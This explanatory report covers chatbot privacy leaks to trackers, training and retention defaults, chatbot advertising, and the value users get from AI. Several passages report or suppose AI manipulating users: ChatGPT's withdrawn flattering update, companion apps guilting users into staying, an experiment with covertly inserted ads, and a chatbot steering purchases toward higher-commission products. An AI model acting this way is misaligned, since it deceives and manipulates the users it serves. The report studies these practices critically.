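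The results on safety are similarly mixed. Risky driving incidents fell by more than a third at one trucking company that combined dashboard cameras with coaching, and by about half at another. But Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller found that after American regulators required electronic logs to stop truckers from driving too many hours, drivers obeyed the limits more often but did not have fewer crashes. At small companies, unsafe driving such as speeding increased, perhaps because drivers were trying to make up for lost time.

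Less is known about whether monitoring makes workers quit. Most research asks workers whether they intend to leave, not whether they do, and a bad employer may both monitor its staff and give them other reasons to go. Workers can weigh monitoring against pay only if they know about it. Since 2022, New York has required private employers that monitor email, phone or internet use to tell new employees in writing, but employees have no right to refuse the monitoring.

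## What chatbot services collect and share

Chatbot users voluntarily type in their symptoms, debts and legal troubles. The company needs that text to produce an answer. Critics object mainly when it also keeps the text for years, trains new models on it or lets advertising companies see parts of it, none of which is necessary to answer the user.

### Where a prompt goes

When someone sends a prompt, the browser encrypts it and sends it to the provider's servers. Encryption prevents eavesdroppers from reading the prompt in transit, but the provider can read it. The provider's software combines the prompt with the provider's instructions and the earlier messages in the conversation, and the model replies to the combined text. The provider then usually saves the exchange in the user's history.

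Other companies often handle some of this data too. IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* explains that even a provider that never sells data shares some of it with cloud hosts, analytics firms, human reviewers and customer-support systems. Contracts and privacy law usually limit what these companies may do with it, and some of the sharing helps detect abuse. But users typically can't find out who may see their conversations, or for how long.

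Many chatbots also build a profile of the user. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes saved memories, which the user has asked the chatbot to keep, from reference memories, which the provider's software infers from past chats. Either kind can be part of the text the model reads before it answers.

In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison got ChatGPT to print its notes on him, which Schneier quotes at length in *What LLMs Know About Their Users*. ChatGPT had recorded that he lived in Half Moon Bay, California, loved pelicans and liked to double-check facts, and had classed nine of his last 121 messages as "bad interaction quality". Schneier expects such profiles to open up "intimate surveillance". Willison could at least read his profile and switch the feature off, which most people can't do with an advertiser's file on them. Spain's data protection agency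 now advises people to review the memory and history of their AI agents, according to Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026).

### How a web page gives a conversation away

Chatbot websites use many of the same third-party trackers as shops and newspapers. A typical tracker sends the tracking company the address and title of each page a visitor opens. On a shoe shop's website the title might be "Men's Running Shoes", but on a chatbot's website it might be "Coping with a cancer diagnosis", because the chatbot software wrote the title from the user's question.

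A conversation's link usually identifies it only by a random code. But You.com included the whole prompt in the link, and Perplexity included roughly the first 30 characters of the first question, according to LeakyLM, a project of the Madrid research institute IMDEA Networks. Even a link with only a random code can expose a conversation if the service lets anyone with the link open it.

Session replay tools such as Microsoft Clarity reveal the most because they record what appears on a page, including a chatbot conversation. Designers use them to see where visitors get stuck. When Jazlan and colleagues typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots, three of them (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent Clarity both the prompt and part of the answer. Genspark also sent the prompt to Google Maps to show a map of nearby places. That transfer at least helped the user, though Genspark could have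 sent Google less.

### Tying each leak to a user's action

Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for leaks on 42 platforms in May 2026. They tested 25 general chatbots and 17 services for education, health or law. On each one they submitted an ordinary question and a sensitive one, then searched the data leaving the browser for the prompt and the title. Twenty-one platforms sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine sent prompts word for word. (Both counts include iAsk twice, because the researchers tested its study tool and its companion mode separately.)

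To learn what caused the leaks, the researchers used VisibleV8, a version of the Chromium browser that logs what the code on a page does. The log showed which company's code read the title, where on the page it found the title and where it sent it. They also ran a separate session for each of five actions: submitting a prompt, opening an earlier conversation, deleting one, scrolling, and clicking an unrelated button. If a tracker received the title when the user opened an earlier conversation but not when the user only submitted a prompt, opening the conversation had triggered the leak.

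Of the nine general chatbots tested this way, six leaked a prompt or title as soon as the user submitted a question, and all nine did when the user opened an earlier conversation. This is mostly because trackers often report a page before the chatbot has written a title for it. Opening an old conversation counts as a new page view, and by then the title is there. On Writesonic, even deleting a conversation sent its title to Google Analytics.

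Many of these leaks could identify the user. On 15 of the 21 platforms, at least one company received both the user's email address and the title or text of the conversation. Some platforms first converted the address into a hash, a string of characters that looks random. But the same address always produces the same hash, so an advertising company that already knows the address can recognize the hash. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent Meta and ByteDance the email address and the conversation's title in a single request.

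Bekos and colleagues accepted all cookies, used free accounts and connected from the eastern United States. They did not test phone apps. Their results show what can leak under ordinary settings, but not whether a user can prevent it by refusing cookies or paying for an account.

### What refusing cookies and paying change

*Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, an IMDEA Networks study by Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, examined ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Le Chat and Meta AI. All nine contacted at least one advertising or tracking service. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps passed on conversation links, titles, prompts or screenshots.

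These totals depend on what counts as an outside company. Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, notes that the researchers counted Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's tracking services as third parties even on those companies' own chatbots. So Gemini appears among the services that share titles, even though Jazlan and colleagues found that it sent them only to Google Analytics, which Google owns.

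Grok shared the most. Zahn reports in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok* that when a user shared a Grok conversation, the page sent a screenshot and the latest prompt to Google, Meta and TikTok. Perplexity's Android app sent the text people typed to Wingify, a testing service.

Refusing cookies helped on some chatbot services. On four of the nine, trackers still collected data after a refusal, according to *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter* (Cornelißen, 2026). Rijo reports that 80.8% of the third-party services stayed active after a refusal. This figure doesn't measure how much data each service received, so refusing may reduce exposure by much more than a fifth.

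If Claude users accepted all cookies, Anthropic's servers forwarded data about their activity to eleven advertising and marketing services, including Facebook and TikTok. Refusing cookies stopped this, but an ad blocker could not, because the data no longer came from the user's browser. LeakyLM found in May that even when users refused cookies, Claude's customer-support tool, Intercom, received the email address and conversation link of every logged-in user.

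Paying for a subscription made no clear difference overall to what the chatbot services shared. ChatGPT was a partial exception in LeakyLM's earlier tests, since it sent conversation titles to Google Analytics only for people logged in to free accounts. The researchers did not test business plans.

### Public links and the responses

Grok made conversation links public by default, and Perplexity did the same for people without an account. On all nine services, anyone with the link to a shared conversation could read it without logging in. Users may not expect this. In July 2026, shared Claude chats turned up in Google's search results.

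IMDEA's researchers also planted test links in Grok conversations. Over the following hours and days, the links received 70 visits from 70 internet addresses in 14 countries. Something had evidently taken the links from the chats, but the visits alone don't show who was responsible. The researchers say they have no evidence that the tracking companies read any conversations.

ndurner, in *LeakyLM*, a critique of the May report, objects that it was more dramatic than its evidence. A leaked link could give a tracker access to the conversation itself only on Grok and in some cases on Perplexity. On ChatGPT and Claude, the trackers received links they could not open, along with some titles and information about the user. This is a fair correction, though a title that names an illness can be revealing enough.

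Some companies have changed their services. Perplexity stopped sending conversation links to Meta on April 3, 2026, three days after a user filed a class action. Bekos and colleagues confirmed that ChatGPT and Grok no longer had the trackers that collected conversation titles, and TheLawGPT fixed its settings after they contacted it. In August, OpenAI updated its privacy policy to mention third-party trackers. But xAI, which makes Grok, had not answered IMDEA's researchers by September, and its conversation links were still public.

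The researchers reported their findings to data protection authorities in the European Union and Britain in April. Spain's authority asked for a discussion at the European Data Protection Board, where national regulators coordinate. Del Castillo (2026) reports in *Investigadores españoles demuestran que ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude y otras IA filtran datos* that European authorities were examining the findings by late September.

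### Training and retention

Separately, companies openly choose to train their models on users' chats. A study of privacy policies found that six leading American AI companies do this, and that some don't let consumers refuse (Stanford University, 2025).

Anthropic used to be an exception, but in August 2025 it announced that it would train on consumer chats unless users opted out. Existing users saw a large "Accept" button and, below it, a smaller switch that allowed training and was already on. The change covered free and paid personal plans but not business plans.

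By late 2025, the three best-known services had similar defaults but kept chats for different periods:

| Service | How users opt out of training | How long the company keeps chats |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Claude | Turn off model training in the privacy settings | Up to five years for training data; up to 30 days after deletion for users who opt out |
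| Gemini | Turn off "Keep Activity" | 18 months by default; up to three years if a human reviewer has seen them; 72 hours with the setting off |

All three companies make exceptions for safety or legal reasons. Google also announced, in a notice quoted by shirohardware (2025), that from September 2, 2025, it would use a sample of the files, photos and videos people share with Gemini to improve its services. Google says it disconnects chats from users' accounts before human reviewers see them, but this protects people less if the chat itself mentions their name or employer.

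An opt-out usually affects only future training, because a company can't easily remove a conversation from a model it has already trained. It also protects only the person who opts out, not the sister or colleague whose troubles they describe.

A court can also override a company's promise to delete data. In May 2025 a judge in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted. The order applied to new chats until that September. It did not affect ChatGPT's enterprise customers, or businesses whose agreements kept OpenAI from storing their data.

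### Purpose or carelessness?

All this could mean that chatbots exist at least partly to collect data, or that their makers added ordinary web analytics without considering what the page title of a private conversation contains.

IMDEA found no clear difference in tracking between free and paid accounts. This counts against the idea that users give up data in exchange for a free service, since paying should then reduce the tracking. But the finding can't show whether companies want the data regardless of payment or are just careless. A company that wants the data would track paying customers too, and a careless one would use the same trackers for both groups because they use the same website. Tests of business plans could help, because a company that wants the data would spare only business customers large enough to demand it, while a careless one would track business customers unless their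 security teams noticed. Neither IMDEA nor Bekos and colleagues tested business plans.

The trackers' code is better evidence. Bekos and colleagues found that the trackers read chatbot titles with the same standard commands they use on any other website, which suggests carelessness. Some companies also removed trackers quickly once somebody noticed them, apparently without harming the service, and this too suggests carelessness.

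Other details look deliberate. After a user's third message, Grok sent Meta and TikTok a custom signal with the conversation's link and title. Someone at xAI must have decided that a third message was worth reporting. Claude's tracking software was set to pass on email addresses but block conversation titles, so someone at Anthropic had considered what advertising companies should receive.

*Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026) confirmed this month that neither Claude nor Perplexity shows ads, so they were not collecting this data to sell space beside their answers. More likely, they collected it because they buy ads themselves. Advertisers use these tools to see which of their ads brought in a new customer. Other companies use chats to target ads, which gives them a stronger motive to collect data.

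Carelessness is therefore the better explanation for most of the leaked titles and prompts. But companies chose to share email addresses with advertising platforms and to make training the default, although training can also give users a better chatbot.

### Chatbots that need less data

Much of this collection is optional, as several existing products show. DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai, for example, offers other companies' models for free. Jazlan and colleagues found that it contacted no third-party trackers. It also removes the user's IP address before forwarding a prompt, so the company that runs the model sees the prompt but can't easily tell who wrote it unless the text identifies them.

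Seven of the 20 chatbots in the same study offered private or temporary chats. In that mode, the researchers saw no conversation content or user identity reach a third party. LeakyLM, however, reports that the leaks it found occurred whether or not people used private mode. The two groups tested at different times and in different ways, and Jazlan and colleagues began recording only after the private chat had started, so they would have missed anything the site sent earlier. The provider may also keep temporary chats, for 30 days at OpenAI and 72 hours at Google under their 2025 rules.

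People can avoid the provider by downloading an open-weight model, which its developer has published for anyone to run. The model works on their own computer, even without an internet connection, so no company receives their prompts. But a model small enough for an ordinary laptop gives worse answers than the largest ones, and a computer that can run a better model is expensive.

A chatbot that keeps nothing can't remember a user's projects from one month to the next, and its provider has fewer records for investigating abuse. Conversations can be saved on the user's device instead of the provider's servers, as Duck.ai has done.

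## How chatbot companies make money from users

OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money by charging for their chatbots' answers, which they could do without storing any data. Advertising is a small but fast-growing part of OpenAI's income, and it gives the company new reasons to care what users ask and buy.

### Where the money comes from

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of income: subscriptions, services for businesses, fees from developers who build its models into their own software, and ads. More than 100 million people now pay for ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). OpenAI's president said in November that businesses bring in more than half of the company's revenue (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026).

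Shopping commissions are a possible fifth source. In September 2025 OpenAI began letting users buy products inside ChatGPT, with merchants paying a small fee on each sale. OpenAI didn't include these fees in its August 2026 list, so they are probably still minor.

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). An annualized figure extrapolates income from a recent period to 12 months. OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates the figure. According to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026), the company adds its income from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products.

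OpenAI's ad revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion in August, which would be 2% of the company's November revenue total. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put the rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That is 4% to 6% of revenue, and the higher figure may be a seasonal peak. Google gets about three-quarters of its revenue from advertising, and Meta gets nearly all of it. OpenAI may come to depend on selling its users' attention, but it does not yet.

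### Ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once called advertising in a chatbot "unsettling" and a last resort. On February 9, 2026, the company began testing it on logged-in American adults who used ChatGPT for free or on Go, its cheap plan. The more expensive plans stayed free of ads. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the rules:

- Ads do not influence answers. They carry a label and appear separately from the answer.
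- OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and the user's earlier responses to ads. Users can turn personalization off.
- Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of views and clicks, but no chats, memories or personal details.
- Ads may not appear near sensitive topics such as health or politics, or in accounts that OpenAI believes belong to someone under 18.

Free users could also turn off ads if they accepted fewer messages a day. This lets them see what they get in return for viewing ads and decide whether it is worth it, a choice most websites and TV channels don't offer.

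OpenAI's ad business grew quickly. The company added Canada, Australia and New Zealand to its plans in March, opened a self-service tool for smaller advertisers in May, and by the end of August was selling ads in more than 40 countries to tens of thousands of advertisers. In *Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth* (2026), John Battelle, a journalist who wrote a history of Google, concluded that Altman was "hoping for a sequel".

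In February, OpenAI said that if several advertisers matched a chat, it would show the most relevant ad first. By August, advertisers in most campaigns paid per click or bid for an outcome such as a purchase, which gives OpenAI a reason to consider price as well as relevance. OpenAI also offers a "pixel", a tracker that advertisers put on their own websites. A tent shop may never learn that a customer asked ChatGPT about camping, but its pixel can send OpenAI a record of the customer's tent purchase. The privacy rules mainly restrict the data OpenAI gives advertisers and deal much less with the data advertisers give OpenAI.

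OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of users' trust and that few people dismissed the ads. These are the company's own measures, and a low dismissal rate could also mean that people didn't notice the ads.

So far, OpenAI earns very little from advertising per user. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so even $3 billion a year in ad revenue comes to less than $3 per person, while someone on a $20 monthly plan pays $240 a year. OpenAI could respond by showing many more ads, or it could decide that ads are not worth risking many subscriptions.

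### What other companies do with chats

Meta uses people's conversations with its AI features to choose which ads they see in its other apps. Because the ads appear elsewhere, users may not connect them to their chats. Someone who asks Meta's chatbot about hiking could later see an ad for boots on Instagram, though nothing in the chat suggested it would be used for advertising. Meta announced the change in 2025 and said it would not use chats about subjects such as religion, health or politics to choose ads.

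Google places ads in AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of its search results, and chooses them based on both the search and the answer. Microsoft sells ads in Copilot and uses the whole conversation to make them more relevant. Microsoft and OpenAI both say that ads do not influence their chatbots' answers. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) collects these descriptions, which come mostly from the companies.

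Claude and Perplexity showed no ads when Zoltan checked this month. Anthropic, which makes Claude, mocked OpenAI's decision to show ads in a series of Super Bowl commercials. Anthropic can more easily do without ads because it sells so much to businesses, which are unlikely to want competitors' offers shown beside their employees' work. Even without ads, Claude's website used tracking cookies.

### How a chatbot could steer its users

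A chatbot has more influence over a purchase than a page of search results if it names one product and explains why that product suits the user. Suppose a chatbot earns commissions on two kettles. The first costs $40, pays a 2% commission, and 10% of users would buy it if the chatbot recommended it. The second costs $60, pays 5%, and 6% would buy it:

> first kettle: $40 × 2% × 10% = 8 cents per recommendation
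>
> second kettle: $60 × 5% × 6% = 18 cents per recommendation

Suppose a chatbot company can recommend either of two kettles and earns more than twice as much by recommending the one that fewer people want. It can favor that kettle without lying about either one, by mentioning it first and describing it more warmly.

Chatbot companies that show ads can also earn more from longer conversations, because each question is another chance to show an ad. A company could end every answer with a tempting suggestion for what to ask next. OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence answers might not prevent this, because the suggestions could increase ad revenue without favoring any advertiser.

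A flat subscription has the opposite effect, because the company receives the same $20 whether the customer sends ten messages or a thousand, while every message costs it money. It therefore gains if customers use the chatbot less, or if it sends their questions to a cheaper model without their noticing. Heavy users have the most to lose from this.

Developers and many businesses pay by the token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes. At $10 per million tokens, a company that requests 10 million answers a month would pay $50,000 if each answer were 500 tokens long and $100,000 if each were 1,000. Some companies also charge for reasoning that the customer cannot read, which makes waste harder to detect. But large customers watch their bills, and a rival whose model does the same work with fewer tokens can win them over.

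There is less evidence that companies act on these incentives. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and said it had given too much weight to their short-term reactions. Flattery might keep people talking, but nothing in the episode shows that OpenAI wanted it for the revenue. Later that year, many Claude users suspected Anthropic of secretly giving them a worse model. Anthropic acknowledged that some answers had gotten worse, blamed three technical faults, and said it never lowers quality because of demand, but users had no way to check.

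The clearest evidence concerns companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. In a 2025 study, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues examined how popular companion apps responded when users said goodbye. About four in ten responses used emotional pressure, such as guilt or the hint of a secret, and experiments showed that such tactics kept people chatting longer. One of the apps used no emotional pressure, so the technology does not make it unavoidable.

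### An experiment with hidden ads

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice paid recommendations inside a chatbot's answers. They built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. Software identified the topic of each conversation, inferred the user's interests, personality and demographics, and picked a product at random from ten that suited the topic. They instructed the model to work that product into its answer.

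The researchers recruited 179 Americans online and told them the study was about the chatbot's personality. They randomly assigned each person to one of six groups of about 30. For each of the two models, one group saw no ads, another saw hidden ads, and a third saw the same ads with a "Sponsored" link in the corner of the answer. Everyone completed three set tasks, such as making a meal plan or drafting a cover letter, and one of their own, then used the chatbot freely for a few minutes.

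Between 67% and 88% of people in the ad groups noticed products or brands in the answers, but fewer recognized them as advertising. One participant thought the chatbot was "just giving suggestions". About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link said they never noticed it, and at most four people clicked on it. Twenty-seven of the 119 people who received ads asked the chatbot about an advertised product, for example whether it was affordable.

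People rated answers with hidden ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads, perhaps because naming a product makes advice sound more specific. Once they knew about the ads, many called the practice manipulative or intrusive. People who had seen the ads labeled also trusted the chatbot less. A company that wanted high ratings would therefore have a reason to make its ad labels as hard to notice as the law allows.

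The ads did little damage to the chatbot's abilities. Its score fell from 64.6% to 62.2% on a broad test of knowledge and from 30.8% to 28.2% on a programming test, while its results in reading and mathematics hardly changed. These drops were too small for a user to detect the ads from the chatbot's performance. However, the version with ads scored lower in every category when another AI model rated whole conversations.

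The study did not measure whether participants bought anything. *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026), an article about the experiment, reports that many participants felt the chatbot had influenced their decisions, but people are often poor judges of what influenced them. The groups were small, the models are now old, and the chatbot inserted an ad whenever the product was remotely relevant. A real company could insert ads less often, making each one harder to spot. It could also learn much more about a user than this chatbot did in half an hour.

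Hidden ads are possible, and many people would miss them. The experiment is not evidence that OpenAI, Google or Microsoft uses them. ChatGPT's ads appear outside the answer, where they are easier to recognize. Outsiders could test OpenAI's promise by asking the same questions from accounts with and without ads, and by checking whether ChatGPT recommends a brand more often after it starts advertising. They would have to repeat each question many times because the answers vary anyway.

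### How ads change the plans without them

Ads can also affect users who never see one. In *Monetizing Intelligence*, Ji and colleagues analyze a chatbot company with no competitors. For each plan it offers, the company chooses the quality of the answers, the amount of advertising and the price. Quality can mean a better model, more computing time per answer or a higher limit on messages. People differ in how much they value quality, and the company can't tell who values it most, so it offers several plans and lets them choose:

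> user's gain = value placed on quality × quality × (1 − *d* × amount of advertising) − price

The amount of advertising runs from 0 to 1, and *d* is the share of quality that users lose when advertising is at its maximum. Users might lose quality because a sponsored suggestion suits them less well, or because they no longer trust the chatbot enough to give it relevant information. Better answers cost more to produce, but they also make ads more valuable, since a chatbot that interprets a request accurately can match it to a better ad.

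Ads make it profitable to serve people who would not pay enough for a subscription. They can also let the company charge subscribers more for an ad-free plan. Suppose a subscriber values the ad-free plan at $30 and could instead take a middle plan that is worth $14 to her and costs $8. She would gain $6 from the middle plan, so the company can charge at most $24 for the ad-free plan before she switches. If putting ads in the middle plan reduces its value to her to $10, she would gain only $2 by switching, so the company can charge up to $28 for the ad-free plan, $4 more for the same service.

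The researchers illustrate this with a case in which the maximum amount of advertising destroys 60% of an answer's quality. Their formulas divide people into four groups, from those who value quality least to those who value it most:

| Share of people | With subscriptions only | With subscriptions and ads | Effect on these people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 25% | No useful service | No useful service | None |
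| Next 42% | No useful service for most | Useful service with the most ads | They gain |
| Next 18% | Ad-free service | Lower quality and some ads | They lose |
| Top 15% | Ad-free service | The same service at a higher price | They lose |

The user who values quality most pays 5% more for an unchanged service. In this case, users who value quality highly lose more than those who value it less gain, so consumer surplus falls, but the company gains more than its users lose overall.

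A limit on advertising can help users or hurt them. In another of the paper's examples, the maximum amount of advertising reduces quality by 90%. If a regulator caps ads at 78% of the maximum, consumer surplus is 0.0490, about 18% higher than under a ban (0.0417) and 55% higher than with no limit (0.0316). The cap prevents the worst damage to quality while still letting ads pay for service. But where some people get no useful service even with ads, as in the table, a slight limit on previously unlimited advertising makes users worse off overall, because the company has less reason to serve the people whom ads had only just made worth serving.

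Nobody has measured how much ads reduce ChatGPT's quality. A labeled box below an answer probably reduces the answer's value to users by far less than 60%, so these examples show the possible direction of the effects but not their size. The plans do resemble ChatGPT's, with ads on the free and cheap ones but not on the expensive ones. The comparison also assumes that the company could survive on subscriptions alone. If it could not, the chatbot might not exist without ads.

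Competition would weaken the result, because a subscriber facing a higher price could switch to Claude. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, by Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), includes competition and effects over time. In its model, a company should show an ad only if the immediate income is worth more than the chance that an ad-free answer will keep the user and eventually sell a subscription. Rivals make ads less attractive because annoyed users can switch. In the paper's simulations, showing many ads raised income at first but later cost the company users and subscribers, and removing the ads did not fully reverse those losses.

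There is some evidence that plans compete with one another, as these models assume. Rosendo-Rios and Shukla (2026), in *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms*, ran four experiments with 1,063 people. When they offered a single ad-supported plan with full features, free users wanted to move up to it, but paying subscribers wanted to move down. When they offered two such plans, more subscribers wanted to stay on their current plan. The experiments measured stated preferences, not purchases, but they show why a company might avoid making its cheaper plan too good.

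### Do losses refute the claim?

One reply to the charge of extraction is that investors appear to be subsidizing OpenAI's users. In the third quarter of 2026, the company had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. It therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar it received, so customers covered less than half of its spending and investors covered the rest. The loss excludes $2.6 billion of employees' stock pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal.

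The reply is partly right, but much of the money OpenAI spends does not go toward answering users. In 2025 it spent about $34 billion, including about $19 billion on research and development and nearly $6 billion on sales and marketing, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). That left roughly $9 billion for everything else, less than its $13 billion in revenue. In early 2026 its gross margin rose to 39%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*, so the direct costs of its services took about 61 cents of each dollar of revenue. The share of free users' costs included in that figure depends on the company's accounting. Paying customers as a group may therefore already cover the cost of their own answers. Investors are mainly funding free users and the development of future models, from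 which they hope to profit.

The subsidy argument fits Anthropic even less well. In the same quarter it had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, about 3 cents per dollar of revenue. Its revenue is not directly comparable with OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. Still, Anthropic's customers pay nearly all of its operating costs, and it does not sell ads.

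A company's owners can also gain while it loses money. OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its early shareholders had therefore become much richer on paper despite the company's losses. A company can also treat some of its customers unfairly while losing money overall.

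Critics answer that companies subsidize users first and extract value from them later, as in Cory Doctorow's account of how platforms decline. OpenAI is under growing pressure to earn more. It expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year, 80% more than it forecast in January, and it plans to go public in 2027. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the company now wants employees to put short-term revenue ahead of gaining users. Its turn to advertising, which Altman had called a last resort, also fits the critics' prediction.

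Although OpenAI wants more revenue, its customers seem to have considerable power over it for now, which limits how much it can extract from them. Its growth in the third quarter came partly from aggressive price cuts, which a company with captive customers would not need. When it released a disappointing model in November, customers did not increase their spending as it had hoped, and revenue stayed flat. It also reversed a decision to stop supplying its models to Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, according to 虎嗅网.

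Doctorow doubts that AI companies will last long enough to exploit their users, because their losses may bankrupt them. Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 is evidence against this, at least for Anthropic. The company raised about $81 billion, and by December 4 its shares were trading 45% above their initial price. OpenAI's position is less secure, but a person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If most of that is cash, it would last nearly three years at this year's rate of spending.

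At its stock market debut, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times a year's revenue at its third-quarter pace. Investors who pay that much expect profits far above today's, and although they could be wrong, their expectation lends some support to the critics' warning. Those profits could come from selling useful services to many more customers, or from cheaper computing. They would come from extraction if Anthropic raised prices or lowered quality for customers who had built their businesses around Claude and could no longer afford to leave.

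## How much users gain from these products

Economists mainly reply to the charge of extraction by arguing that users gain far more from digital products than the owners do. Most people pay nothing for a search engine or a chatbot, so its price is a poor measure of its value to them. Economists instead estimate that value by asking people how much money they would want to give the product up. The smallest amount a person would take is called their willingness to accept.

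### What it would take to give up AI

In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American adults who used AI whether they would give up ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and all similar tools for a month in exchange for a payment. Each person saw one amount, drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. *What is Generative AI Worth?* analyzes 1,908 replies.

A yes-or-no question is easier to answer than "What is AI worth to you?", but it reveals little about any one person. Someone who refuses $50 might have taken $60 or held out for $1,000. The researchers therefore compared the groups who had seen different payments, and fitted a smooth curve to the share who refused in each. The median and mean they report imply roughly this curve:

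> share who keep AI = 1 ÷ (1 + *r*), where *r* is (payment ÷ $11.48) raised to the power 0.41

| Payment for one month without AI | Share of users who would keep AI |
|---|---|
| $1 | 73% |
| $10 | 51% |
| $20 | 44% |
| $50 | 35% |
| $100 | 29% |
| $200 | 24% |
| $500 | 18% |

Half of users would give up AI for $11.48, the median. The mean is $124.50, found by adding up the share of users who would still refuse at each dollar up to $500. For example, 29% would refuse $100, so the hundredth dollar adds 29 cents to the mean.

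The researchers then multiplied the mean by the number of American users, which they took from another survey:

> $124.50 × 115.33 million users × 12 months ≈ $172 billion a year

This total already accounts for subscription fees. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month for a chatbot and would accept $50 to go without it for a month. She would also save the $20 fee, so the chatbot must be worth $70 a month to her, which leaves her a gain of $50 after she pays for it.

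The same method gave $116 billion in July 2025, when the mean was $98 and the median $3.39. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* has since raised the estimate to $183 billion for July 2026. All the growth after March came from new users, while the average value per user fell slightly.

### Why a few high answers matter so much

The mean is almost 11 times the median. If every user gained the median amount, the total would be about $16 billion a year instead of $172 billion.

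The mean is the right measure for estimating users' total gain. Suppose five people value AI at $0, $2, $11, $110 and $500 a month. Together they would lose $623 if AI disappeared, which is five times the mean of $124.60. Five times the median is only $55. The median is a better guide to the typical user, who apparently gets about $11 of value a month.

But the mean depends heavily on the people who value AI most. If the fifth person's value were $1,000, the mean would rise to $224.60, but the median would not change. In the real survey, more than two-thirds of the $124.50 comes from the part of the curve above $100. Nearly half comes from the part between $200 and $500, where the researchers tested only those two payments.

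The estimate may be too high or too low at that end. The fitted curve has about 18% of users refusing $500, but the paper reports that only 12% did, so the curve may be too high there. But the researchers also capped each user's value at $500 a month, and some of those who refused may depend on AI for their living. With a cap of $100 a month, the total would still be about $53 billion.

### Can people's answers be trusted?

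Nobody in the survey received the payment or lost access to AI. People often overstate values when no money is at stake, but they can also understate them. Collis reports in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI* that people wanted 3.5 times as much to give up Facebook when the offer was real. Whether this holds for chatbots is unknown. The respondents came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, and may be keener on technology than other AI users.

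In *What AI is actually worth*, the blogger stevenc81 puts a defensible total at about $25 billion. Much of the reduction comes from adjusting for the fact that people typically demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it. A 2002 review of many studies put the average ratio at about seven to one, and dividing $124.50 by seven leaves about $18 a month.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues chose the higher measure because people already have these tools. That is reasonable for estimating how much users would lose without them. The lower measure is more relevant to how much a company could charge, since someone who would hate to lose a chatbot may still be unable to afford $124.50 a month.

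stevenc81 also asks why about 94% of ChatGPT's weekly users weren't paying $20 a month in early 2026 if the service was worth $124.50 to them. The two facts are compatible. A subscription buys only the difference between the paid version and the free one, and by the fitted curve most users would give up AI altogether for $20. The refusals to subscribe do confirm that the mean is a poor description of the typical user.

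The blogger also deducts for free substitutes, such as Google Search and Wikipedia, but respondents would have kept those, so their answers should already allow for them. The answers don't allow for switching to another chatbot, because the survey asked people to give up all chatbots at once. Someone who lost only ChatGPT could use Gemini and might hardly notice. The $124.50 is therefore the value of chatbots in general, and no single company could threaten to take it away.

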